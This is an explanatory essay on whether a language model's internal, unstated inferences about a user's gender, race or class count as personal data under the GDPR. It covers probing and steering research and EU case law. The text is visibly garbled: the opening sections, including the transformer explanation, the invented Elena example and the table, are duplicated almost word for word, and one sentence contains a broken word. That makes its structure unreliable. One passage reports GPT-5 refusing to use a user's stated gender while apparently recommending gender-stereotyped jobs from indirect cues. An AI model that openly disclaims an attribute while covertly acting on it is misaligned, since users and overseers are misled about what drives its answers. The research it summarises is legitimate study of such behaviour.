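# Are demographic inferences held only in a model's activations personal data?

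## What does it mean for an inference to exist only in activations?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. While processing a message, the model can form an internal representation of the user's gender, race, age or social class. That representation can change the answer even when the answer never mentions those traits.

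European data protection law gives people rights over information about them and puts duties on whoever handles it. Its central statute is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. When legislators adopted it, a company that had inferred a customer's gender would normally have recorded it in a database field. It is unsettled whether the GDPR also covers an inference that is not recorded in any field, sentence or file. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on this, so much of the argument relies on analogy.

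### From message to reply

Most chatbots use a kind of neural network called a transformer. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) outlines how transformers work. The sizes below are for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a model studied in that paper.

Software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with 2,880 entries in GPT-OSS. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which this model has 24. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a message can contain information about a name at the start. A second module in each layer processes each token's vector separately. Both modules compute a result from the vector and add it back in,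 so the vector is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

A model's weights are numbers fixed in training, and they are the same for every user. Its activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a particular input. With 24 layers and one vector of 2,880 numbers per layer, the model produces 69,120 numbers for each token, or about two million for a thirty-token message. None of these numbers is labelled, and the model's design doesn't set any of them aside for gender.

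To find out whether gender is nonetheless recoverable, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes used logistic regression. Given an activation vector *h*, such a probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *w* is a list of learned coefficients, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The list *w* defines a direction, and the product *w·h* measures how far the activations lie along it. The probe then squeezes that distance into a probability between 0 and 1. One detail of the training has some legal interest. The invented users in the training messages described themselves and also other people with different attributes (a poor user with a rich neighbour, for instance), so that the probe would learn to pick out the user's own attributes and ignore those of people the user merely mentioned.

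### An invented example

In an invented example, Elena logs in to a career advice chatbot. She gives her name, says she works as a nurse, and asks for ideas for her next job. The chatbot suggests a few courses and roles. Neither its reply nor any reasoning it shows mentions gender, and the company saves no note about gender. An auditor with access to the model's internals then runs a probe on the activations at the last token of Elena's message, and the probe gives a probability of 0.97 for "female".

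The auditor calculated the probability of 0.97, which corresponds to a value of about 3.5 for *w·h + b* in the formula above. The chatbot did not need to calculate either number. Without the auditor, the activations would still have been well to one side along the direction *w*, but no one would have had a probability to read. The probability also does not prove that gender affected the advice. To test that, researchers use steering, which means changing the activations along the chosen direction and checking whether the output changes. The example is plausible, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found both representations of this kind and shifts in output under steering in four open models.

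### Five places where a fact about a user can sit

| Place | What it holds in Elena's case |
|---|---|
| The message | Her first name and her job, in her own words |
| The weights | General patterns, such as an association between nursing and women; in all likelihood nothing about Elena |
| The activations | A representation from which a probe predicts "female" at 0.97 |
| The output | Career suggestions, with no mention of gender |
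| A stored memory or log | The transcript, and perhaps a saved note that she is a nurse called Elena |

Weights and activations are easy to confuse because both are long lists of numbers inside the model. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Staufer, 2025) is about the weights. Staufer would count an association of a person, a property and a value as personal data if the person is identifiable and the model has learned the association well enough for someone to recover it.

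## What does it mean for an inference to exist only in activations?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. While processing a user's message, it can form an internal representation of the user's gender, race, age or social class. That representation can change the answer even when the displayed text never mentions these traits.

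European data protection law gives people rights over information about them and places duties on whoever handles it. Its central statute is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. When legislators adopted the GDPR, a company that inferred a customer's gender would normally have stored the result in a database field. It is unsettled whether the GDPR also covers an inference that is not recorded in a field, a sentence or a file. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on this, so much of the argument relies on analogy.

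### From message to reply

Most chatbots use a kind of neural network called a transformer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) outline how transformers work in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. The sizes below are for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a model they studied.

Software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which has 2,880 entries in GPT-OSS. The vectors then pass through a stack of 24 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a message can contain information about a name at the start. A second module in each layer processes each token's vector separately. Both modules compute something from the vector and add the result to it, so the vector is a running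 total. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they are the same for every user. Its activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while it handles a particular input. Counting one vector of 2,880 numbers for each of its 24 layers, the model produces 69,120 activations per token, or about two million for a message of thirty tokens. None of these numbers is labeled, and the model's design does not set any of them aside for gender.

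To find out whether gender is nonetheless recoverable, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes used logistic regression. Given an activation vector *h*, such a probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *w* is a list of learned coefficients, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The list *w* defines a direction, and the product *w·h* measures how far the activations lie along it. The formula squeezes that distance into a probability between 0 and 1. One detail of the training has some legal interest. The invented users in the training messages described themselves and also other people with different attributes (a poor user with a rich neighbour, for instance), so that the probe would learn to pick out the user's own attributes and ignore everyone else's.

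### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, Elena logs in to a career-advice chatbot, gives her name, says she works as a nurse, and asks for ideas for her next job. The chatbot suggests a few courses and roles. Neither its reply nor any reasoning it shows mentions gender, and the company saves no note about it. An auditor then runs a probe on the model's activations at the last token of Elena's message, and the probe gives a probability of 0.97 for "female".

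The auditor calculated the figure of 0.97, which corresponds to a value of about 3.5 for *w·h + b* in the formula above. The chatbot did not need to calculate either number. Without the auditor, the activations would still have lain well to one side, but there would have been no probability to read. The reading also does not prove that gender affected the advice. Researchers test for that by steering, which means changing the activations along the chosen direction and seeing whether the output changes. The example is realistic, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found such representations in four open models and could shift some outputs by steering.

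### Five places where a fact about a user can sit

| Place | What it holds in Elena's case |
|---|---|
| The message | Her first name and her job, in her own words |
| The weights | General patterns, such as an association between nursing and women; in all likelihood nothing about Elena |
| The activations | A representation from which a probe predicts "female" at 0.97 |
| The output | Career suggestions, with no mention of gender |
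| A stored memory or log | The transcript, and perhaps a saved note that she is a nurse called Elena |

Weights and activations are easy to confuse because both are long lists of numbers inside the model. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Staufer, 2025) covers facts that a model learns in training and keeps in its weights. It defines personal data in a model as associations between an identifiable person, a property and a value that someone could recover from the model. *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025), an expert report for the Council of Europe's data protection committee, describes a chatbot that attributed crimes to a German journalist who had covered the trials, because his name had so often appeared near those crimes in the training text. That error was in the weights before any user typed a word. In Elena's case, the model learned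 a general pattern about nurses and first names in training, and applied it to her only when it processed her message.

An inference held only in activations can easily end up in the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the term "user model" for the inferences a model makes about its user.

An unverbalised inference is present in a model's activations but absent from its output, its visible reasoning and any stored record. By contrast, one experiment in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes the model write its inference down. A user writes about lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for the information box that a Wikipedia article about them would have. The box has a field for gender, so the model has to state the gender it has inferred.

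Memory features complicate this a little. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a figure that ChatGPT's memory held the first names of 15% of its users in June 2024, and they note that the feature began drawing on all past conversations in 2025. In their own tests, they imitated memory by placing saved preferences in the text that the model reads before the user's message. If Elena's chatbot works that way, the company only needs to keep her name and job for the model to compute a similar representation of her gender at each visit. Each set of activations is still short-lived, and nobody has stored the inference.

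### The GDPR's terms

The GDPR's definition of personal data, in Article 4(1), is "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That person is the data subject, here Elena. Article 4(2) defines processing as any operation on personal data, including collection, storage, use and erasure. The controller is whoever decides the purposes and means of the processing, here the company that runs the career service. If the company rents the model from another firm that acts on its behalf, that firm is a processor. Under Article 3, the GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the Union, whether or not those people pay.

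The fullest official reading of the definition is *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007) by the Article 29 Working Party, which was an independent EU advisory body. The opinion interprets the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with a nearly identical definition, and splits that definition into four elements.

"Any information" covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, in any format. The Working Party expressly included binary code in a computer's memory. The information need not be true, so a wrong guess about Elena could also qualify.

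The "relating to" requirement excludes more information. Information relates to a person if it is about them, if someone uses it or is likely to use it to evaluate or influence them, or if its use is likely to affect their rights and interests. The Working Party's example is the value of a house, which is only information about an object when it illustrates local prices but becomes personal data when it is used to help determine the owner's tax. An association between nursing and women seems similar. In the weights it is a fact about an occupation, and it becomes difficult to classify when the model applies it to Elena.

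A person is "identified" when someone has distinguished them from everyone else in a group, and "identifiable" when that has not happened yet but is possible. This part of Elena's case is easier because she has an account. She is also a "natural person", which means a human being rather than a company.

These definitions may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing Article 4(1) in its Digital Omnibus package. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to negotiate to keep the present wording, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

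### What is in dispute

Elena's message is already personal data because it contains her name and occupation and arrives through her account. Running the model on it is already processing, because Article 4(2) lists "use" and covers automated operations. A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took the preliminary view that ChatGPT's prompts and outputs are a stage of processing for which OpenAI needs a legal basis, according to Mondaq's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*. The taskforce also held that a provider cannot make users responsible for the personal data they type in, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

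So the company owes Elena duties whether or not activations count as personal data. The narrower dispute is whether the representation of her as female is a further item of personal data, with its own duties, or only a step in processing the message.

On the second view, the activations are the message in another form. The company has one set of data about Elena and uses it to answer her, and the numbers computed in between are no more a separate record than the intermediate sums in a calculator. On the first view, the activations add something Elena did not supply. She gave her name and job, but the model's answer may also depend on her gender.

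The first view has some official support. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) tre inferred data as "new" personal data that the data subject did not provide. But the examples there are credit scores, marketing segments and health-risk groups, all of which a controller can look up. Extending the point to activations is an argument by analogy, and it has to address the fact that Elena's company has never seen the inference. The Working Party's 2007 opinion requires a separate assessment of whether each item of data relates to a person, even within a single document, so the status of the message does not settle the status of everything the model derives from it.

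The company could be profiling Elena when it runs her message through the model, even if the activations contain no further personal data. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and it doesn't require the processing to produce new data. The Article 29 Working Party makes the purpose of evaluating someone part of the test, so the company would probably answer that its purpose was to give career advice.

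### Why the answer matters

Suppose Elena asks the company for all the data it holds on her. Her messages, the replies, her account details and any saved notes may be a complete answer if the inference is only a step in processing, but the answer is incomplete if the inference is a further item of data. The Article 29 Working Party reads the right of access as covering the input data, the profile itself and the segments in which a controller has placed someone, and it applies the right to correct errors to all of these. It also expects controllers to explain profiling to people in advance, which would be hard for a company that does not know which inferences its model makes.

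If the inference about Elena's gender is its own item of data, the company also has to say what it is for. Elena gave her name so that the chatbot could address her and her job so that it could advise her. The guidelines give the example of an app that collects location data to find nearby restaurants, then uses the data to infer that the user comes home late and might want pizza. That further use may need new consent.

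Article 9 gives stricter protection to special category data, which include race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Elena's case does not raise an Article 9 issue because gender is not on the list, but a surname that triggered a representation of race would. The guidelines accept that a controller can create special category data by inferring them from innocuous data, for example by inferring a health condition from food shopping records.

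Either answer creates problems. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) argues that, in American law, rights of access, correction and deletion presume that someone can locate the information. Such rights are a poor fit for two million unlabelled numbers per message. *The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) warned that the broad definition could end up applying data protection to practically all information. But if the inference falls outside the definition, a company could let a customer's gender shape its advice and truthfully tell her that it holds no data on her gender. The Article 29 Working Party recognised both problems in 2007. It cautioned against overstretching the rules, but preferred to keep the definition wide and look for flexibility in how the duties apply.

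## Do language models represent their users' demographics?

The legal dispute only matters in practice if models form representations of their users in ordinary conversations. Researchers have looked for these representations with probes and steering. Probes do very well when a user states a trait or gives a strong cue such as a first name, but much worse on conversations that real people wrote. An attribute that a probe can read also sometimes has no measurable effect on the model's answer.

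### How researchers train and test a probe

Researchers often shorten the formula from Elena's case to p = sigmoid(*w·h* + *b*). To find *w* and *b*, they start with conversations in which they already know the user's gender. They run each one through the language model without changing its weights, and save the activation vector *h* at a chosen layer and token. Then they adjust *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. A probe with thousands of coefficients can memorise its training examples, so researchers penalise large coefficients and score the probe on conversations kept out of training. They usually train a separate probe for each layer and report the best.

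Researchers also steer the model, because a high probe score does not show that the model uses the attribute. While the model writes its reply, they replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction associated with the attribute (often the probe's *w*) and α sets the strength of the push, with negative values reversing it. If the replies become more stereotypically male or female as α changes, the direction can control the output. This does not quite show that the model relies on the direction in normal operation, because a strong push can produce activations that no real message would.

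### The first probes for user attributes

Much of this research follows *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024). They trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, for four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic class. They could not find a suitable set of real conversations labelled with the user's attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900, each with an invented user of an assigned age, gender, education or class. For a male user, they instructed the model to make sure that the conversation reflected his gender. They had planned to include non-binary users, but dropped the category because the generated text confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

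Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and took the activations at its final token. These probes were right for 94% to 98% of held-out conversations, depending on the attribute. For the "control" probes, they added nothing and took the activations at the end of the user's message. These were right for 91% to 96%. The control probes are the better guide to inferences the model doesn't state, because the added sentence prompts the model to state the attribute and isn't present in ordinary chatbot conversations.

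They then steered the model on 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question they produced one reply steered towards "female" and one towards "male", or the equivalent for the other attributes, and asked GPT-4 to identify which was which. When they steered with the control probes' directions, GPT-4 was right for 93% of the gender questions, 97% of the socioeconomic status questions and all of the age and education questions. In one example, the chatbot listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii before steering, but told the user there were no direct flights after being steered towards low socioeconomic status.

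The reading probe predicted users' gender more accurately than the control probe (94% against 91%), but it was worse at steering the replies, succeeding on only 80% of the gender questions.

Chen and colleagues also let 19 people use a chatbot with a dashboard that displayed the probes' output. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Always guessing "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right between 82% and 86% of the time, since all 19 participants had degrees and 17 were between 18 and 34. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). In one case, the dashboard's error matched the chatbot's advice. It showed a man as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses for him to wear to a party.

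### How much does the wording give away?

In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how much of this accuracy requires a language model at all. A probe could score well simply because the user's words reveal the answer to any classifier that counts words. Garg therefore compares each probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input, which the researcher chooses in advance. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

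U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple description, and a U of 1 means it recovers everything there is to recover.

For the Llama-2-Chat probes, Garg's simple description was a weighted count of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. A classifier trained on these counts, with no access to any model's activations, did about as well as the probes.

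| Attribute | Guessing the commonest group | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counts, whole conversation | Word counts, user's turns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Class | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The reading probe for gender has an accuracy of 0.94, and the floor is 0.92. Garg could not estimate the ceiling here and set it at 1, the highest possible value. So U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, or 0.27 with unrounded figures. The probe is only about a quarter of the way from the word counts' accuracy to the ceiling. For the control probe, U is slightly negative. Because the floor and ceiling are so close, a difference of one or two points changes U a great deal, so Garg relies more on comparing accuracy directly with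 the floor. Every reading probe falls within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe falls below the floor.

Chen and colleagues anticipated a similar objection. Their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and they took this as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. But accuracy could also rise with depth if the cues were all in the wording, because each layer can add more cues from earlier words to the last token's activations.

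Some of the cues the word-count classifier learned reflected GPT-3.5's way of writing characters rather than the users' demographics. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

Garg's conclusion is limited. The two models wrote the conversations to display the attribute, so the label is in the text. The published accuracies therefore neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its users' demographics. A better test would use conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute. Garg's comparison also does not undermine some other probing results. For instance, probes on larger Llama-2 models predict the coordinates of places around the world far better than the spelling of their names does. The comparison has no bearing on the steering results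 either, because it does not test whether a model uses the information a probe reads.

The floor is relevant to the view that activations are just the message in another form. According to Garg, anything above the floor is what the model adds, either from its training or by computation. The model has little to add about a user's gender if she writes that she is six months pregnant, but if a user gives only a surname, any representation of race has to draw on associations learned in training.

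### From stated traits to names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a test of this sort in December 2025. They trained probes only on conversations in which users stated their traits, then applied them to conversations in which users gave just a name, a job or a hobby. They used four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. The training set had 2,500 messages from users who declared themselves male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor, plus 500 that disclosed nothing. A quarter of the messages were in languages other than English.

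They measured the probes by AUC. For gender, this is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUC on stated traits was 0.999 for Qwen, 0.995 for Magistral, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo. By Garg's standard these figures are weak evidence, since the text already says "I'm a woman". The probes also remained accurate when the user mentioned somebody else (in one message, a poor Black man gives up his seat to a pregnant user) and when the conversation went on for several more turns.

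The results on indirect cues, such as Elena's first name, are more informative. The name tests used the 50 most common male and 50 most common female first names in US census records, and 50 common surnames each for Black and White Americans. Magistral's probes predicted the usual gender of a first name with an AUC of 0.989 and the predominant race of a surname with an AUC of 0.984. The other three models showed the same pattern.

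The probes' scores also varied with the user's job. Across 50 occupations, their gender scores tended to follow the share of women in each job in US labour statistics. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.866 for Qwen, 0.823 for GPT-OSS and 0.785 for Magistral. The class scores followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen.

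They also tested tastes and possessions, using an earlier survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, such as briefcases and hip hop, on scales of gender, race and class. GPT-OSS's activations put pairs of items in the same order as the survey 80.3% of the time for gender and race, and 68.3% for class. The stereotypes probably come from the training text. In a sample of OLMo's published training text, the gender balance of each occupation correlated at 0.795 with OLMo's internal gender scores, although the correlation does not prove the cause.

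Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested steering by asking the models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user's name was Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. As they steered harder along the race direction, the answers moved steadily from one country to the other, and the gender and class directions had similar effects. But these questions come close to asking for the attribute itself, and the researchers did not test steering on ordinary advice. The experiment therefore shows that the directions can control guesses about a user, but not that they control career suggestions.

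### GPT-5's refusals and its advice

The career test measured only outputs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 200 pairs of jobs, each with one stereotypically male job and one stereotypically female job, and asked which would suit the user better. In one version, the user stated a gender. In the other, the only clue to gender was a sport mentioned in the text that stands in for the chatbot's memory. The researchers had chosen the sports using the probes' gender scores.

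GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, refused more than 98% of the requests from users who stated their gender and responded with requests for more context. When users mentioned only a sport, it recommended jobs that followed gender stereotypes, but the paper describes the size of this effect in two ways. Its text says that GPT-5 recommended male-stereotyped jobs in 82.7% of cases with a male-associated sport and 62.5% with a female-associated one, a gap of about 20 percentage points. A caption describes the same figures as shares of *stereotypical* recommendations, which would make 62.5% the share of female-stereotyped jobs and the gap about 45 points.

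GPT-5's answers don't show whether it made an unverbalised inference about the user's gender. It might have gone from the sport to gender and from gender to the job, or straight from the sport to the job if its training text mentions both in similar contexts. The answers would be the same either way. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say roughly that GPT-5 refuses to use gender openly and then uses it covertly, but they never read its activations, which OpenAI does not make available.

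Part of this gap remains for open models too. With only a first name in memory, GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to those with male-sounding names. Researchers have found both a representation of gender and gendered suggestions in this model, but they have not tested whether removing the representation would even out the suggestions.

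### Does this answer Garg's objection?

Language models do, in part, represent their users' demographics. A word-count classifier that has only seen users write "I'm a man" cannot learn that Connor is usually a man's name. Nobody appears to have measured how well word counts alone would do in this experiment, but Garg did so for a similar one about truth. Earlier researchers had trained probes to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes were right 97% of the time on the new topic, while word counts scored 49%, no better than chance. If the same holds for names, wording alone would explain very little of an AUC of 0.989, and the activations must contain something the model learned in training.

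It is harder to say whether what the probes detect concerns the user. Older language software gave each word a single fixed vector, and researchers found gender stereotypes in those vectors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti present their work as an extension of those findings. So a probe might detect the female associations of the word "nurse", which are there whoever the nurse is, even if the model never attached them to the user. The rich neighbours in the training messages partly guard against this, but in the name and job tests, users spoke only about themselves. A follow-up could run the probes on "my sister is a nurse" to see whether the user's own score changes, and compute a floor from the old fixed vectors as well as from word counts.

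The difference matters for Elena because the legal argument depends on the model representing *her* as female. The evidence from names and jobs makes such a representation likely but doesn't quite isolate it.

### Conversations that people actually wrote

All the probes described so far were trained on invented users, and the names and jobs appeared in short messages with little else in them. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (June 2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues used two collections of real conversations between language models and people who reported their own demographics. One has 8,011 conversations from the PRISM project, with participants from 75 countries. The other has 26,521 conversations, with participants from India and the United States. They trained probes at every layer of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

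The probes mostly beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The researchers scored them by macro F1, which combines how often a probe's labels are right with how many of each group's members it identifies, and weights all groups equally. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 when the probe chose among all the groups, and around 70 when it chose between two groups of equal size. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

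Asking a model directly did not work much better. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to state the demographics of the PRISM users. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

These results are a much better guide to everyday use than the role-played conversations, but they have limits. The participants were paid, and three-quarters of the conversations in the larger collection began with an opening line that the organisers supplied, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry, which may contain no clue to the user's gender. Users hardly ever stated their demographics, whereas a career chatbot that knows a customer's name and occupation has far more information from which to infer them. A low score can also mean that a simple probe missed information that was present in the activations. However,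 the probes were compared with guessing, not with word counts, so even their modest success may partly reflect the users' wording.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then appended questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the conversations and compared the answers. Where the recommended salary showed a statistically significant difference between the two most different demographic groups, the difference averaged $342 and was at most $883. Between individual conversations, it was up to $20,000. The best predictor was the topic of the earlier conversation. Llama recommended higher salaries to people who had been discussing luxury travel and lower ones to people who had been looking for a job or budgeting.

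The topic of a conversation can be a proxy for the user's demographics. Younger people in PRISM asked about job searches more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. A language model could treat age groups differently in this way without representing anyone's age. But when the researchers added topic to their statistical model, the influence of the demographic variables typically fell by only about 15%.

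### What a model can reveal and what it uses

First names, which gave good results in short messages, had much less effect in an August 2026 study of workplace writing. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. One was full of hedges, tag questions, warm adjectives and the word "we", features that linguists have found more often in women's writing. The other was more direct. They then added an instruction to sign the document with a typically male or female name.

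The study's probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the gender of the name with 71.7% accuracy at the best layer and 61% to 68% at most later layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The name had almost no effect on the replies, but requests in the style associated with women received plainer and less formal text. The probes also identified the style 98.8% of the time, although a word counter could probably do the same, since GPT-4 had written the hedging words into the requests.

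This does not necessarily contradict Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's near-perfect results for names. Their users introduced themselves in a sentence or so, and the probe read the last token. In the workplace study, the name was one detail in a longer request, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens, which would dilute the name's effect. A name at the foot of a letter is also weaker evidence of who is typing than "My name's Connor". The study's conclusion that a model can encode a name's gender without using it is less certain than it seems, because the replies in the name test appear to come from GPT-4 and the activations from Llama. Showing that a model doesn't use a representation requires measuring both its replies and its activations.

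Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how Mistral-7B represents survey respondents, rather than its users. Each prompt described a person by two traits, such as age group and political party, and the model predicted that person's answers to opinion polls. Robbani distinguishes three properties of the information in the model's activations. It is readable if a probe can extract it, faithful if the activations are similar for groups that answer polls similarly in real life, and used if changing it changes the model's answers.

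Mistral did well on the first two. In one small component of the eleventh layer, the distances between groups followed the real differences in opinion for all six pairs of traits that Robbani tested, though only weakly for race and religion. But the model's answers barely depended on the respondent's stated identity. Replacing that whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their average error. In one example, the predictions shifted by 1.7 points between two age groups whose real answers differed by 11 points.

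When Robbani copied activations from one identity into another, the clearest effect on the answers was for race combined with political ideology, where the internal map was among the least accurate. The most accurate map, for age and party, had no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A better probe result therefore does not make it more likely that the model uses the attribute. Robbani tested only one model, changed one layer at a time, and used openly stated identities, so the results cannot show how often a chatbot's inferences about a real user have no effect on its answers.

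Conversely, a representation may be able to change behaviour even when behavioural tests find no effect. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how three open models represent a user's expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences by self-described beginners, and used the difference as a direction. The further a message's activations lie along this direction, the higher the user's expertise score. They asked the models 2,000 work-related questions, adding a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and measured the expertise score and the reading level of the reply.

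According to Fuentes and Mueller, the score changed with gender, race and income, while the reading level changed mainly with income. In a separate test with CVs for an IT job, steering Gemma-2-2B along this direction towards expertise raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it the other way lowered the share to 24.8%. Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

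Part of this evidence is shaky. The caption to the main results reports no significant differences for gender or race, which is hard to reconcile with the text. The firmest finding is therefore about income, where the bias also appeared in the replies. In Llama-3-8B, however, the candidates the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. The study is still useful because it widens the kind of inference at issue. The users had stated their demographics, so the models did not need to infer them, but the models represented an unstated judgement of the user's competence, which an employer or a lender might care about more than gender.

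Switching off the units that seem to represent an attribute may not settle whether a model uses it. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) tried a similar method for race and ethnicity in three open models. The texts were about people other than the models' users, and included hospital notes that mentioned a patient's race directly or hinted at it, for instance by recording a need for a Spanish interpreter. The researchers located individual units associated with each group and forced their activations strongly in the opposite direction. Some of the biased predictions changed, but substantial effects remained, and the researchers concluded that the information was spread over many units. If demographic information about users is spread out in the same way, an answer that stays the same after such a change may still depend on the attribute through other units.

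## When is an inference about someone personal data?

Whether a model uses what it represents about a user also matters legally, because information can count as personal data on account of its effect on someone. The definition requires that the information relate to a person, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has held that it can do so through its content, purpose or effect. In 2017 the court applied this approach and ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script, which are inferences about what the candidate knows, were personal data. But in 2014 it had ruled that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not. The activations that represent Elena as female resemble both the comments and the legal analysis in some ways.

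### Where the tests came from

The approach goes back to the Article 29 Working Party's 2005 paper on radio tags. The Working Party wrote that data relate to someone if they refer to the person's identity, characteristics or behaviour, or if they help determine how others treat or evaluate that person.

In its 2007 opinion, the Working Party turned this into three tests: content, purpose and result. Passing any one is enough. The result test, which the CJEU later called effect, covers information that nobody collected to judge anyone. The opinion gives the example of a taxi firm that tracks its cars by satellite so that it can send the nearest one to each customer. The data describe cars, but they can also relate to the drivers, because the system would let the firm see who speeds and who is resting outside the car, even though it isn't trying to assess them. The impact doesn't have to be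 major, as long as the person may be treated differently from other people because of the processing.

### A legal analysis that was not personal data

The opinion did not bind the courts, and the CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014) took a narrower view. Three people had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. The immigration service rejected YS's application and granted the other two without giving reasons. All three asked for the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer explained the decision. A minute listed facts about the applicant, such as name, gender, ethnicity and religion, and then assessed them under the relevant law. The legal analysis ranged from a few sentences to several pages and sometimes discussed whether the applicant's statements were credible.

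The CJEU held that the facts about the applicant were personal data, including any that appeared within the legal analysis, but that the analysis itself was not. It reasoned that the analysis was at most information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. It added that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and have errors corrected, and an applicant cannot check a legal analysis for accuracy in that way. Access to the analysis would instead serve the right to see administrative documents, which data protection law does not cover.

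The court had followed its Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a ruling. Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) recounts her argument that only information about facts can be personal data, whether a fact is expressed objectively, as a weight in kilos, or subjectively, as "obese". In her view, the reasoning that leads someone to call a person obese is not a fact, and neither is legal analysis.

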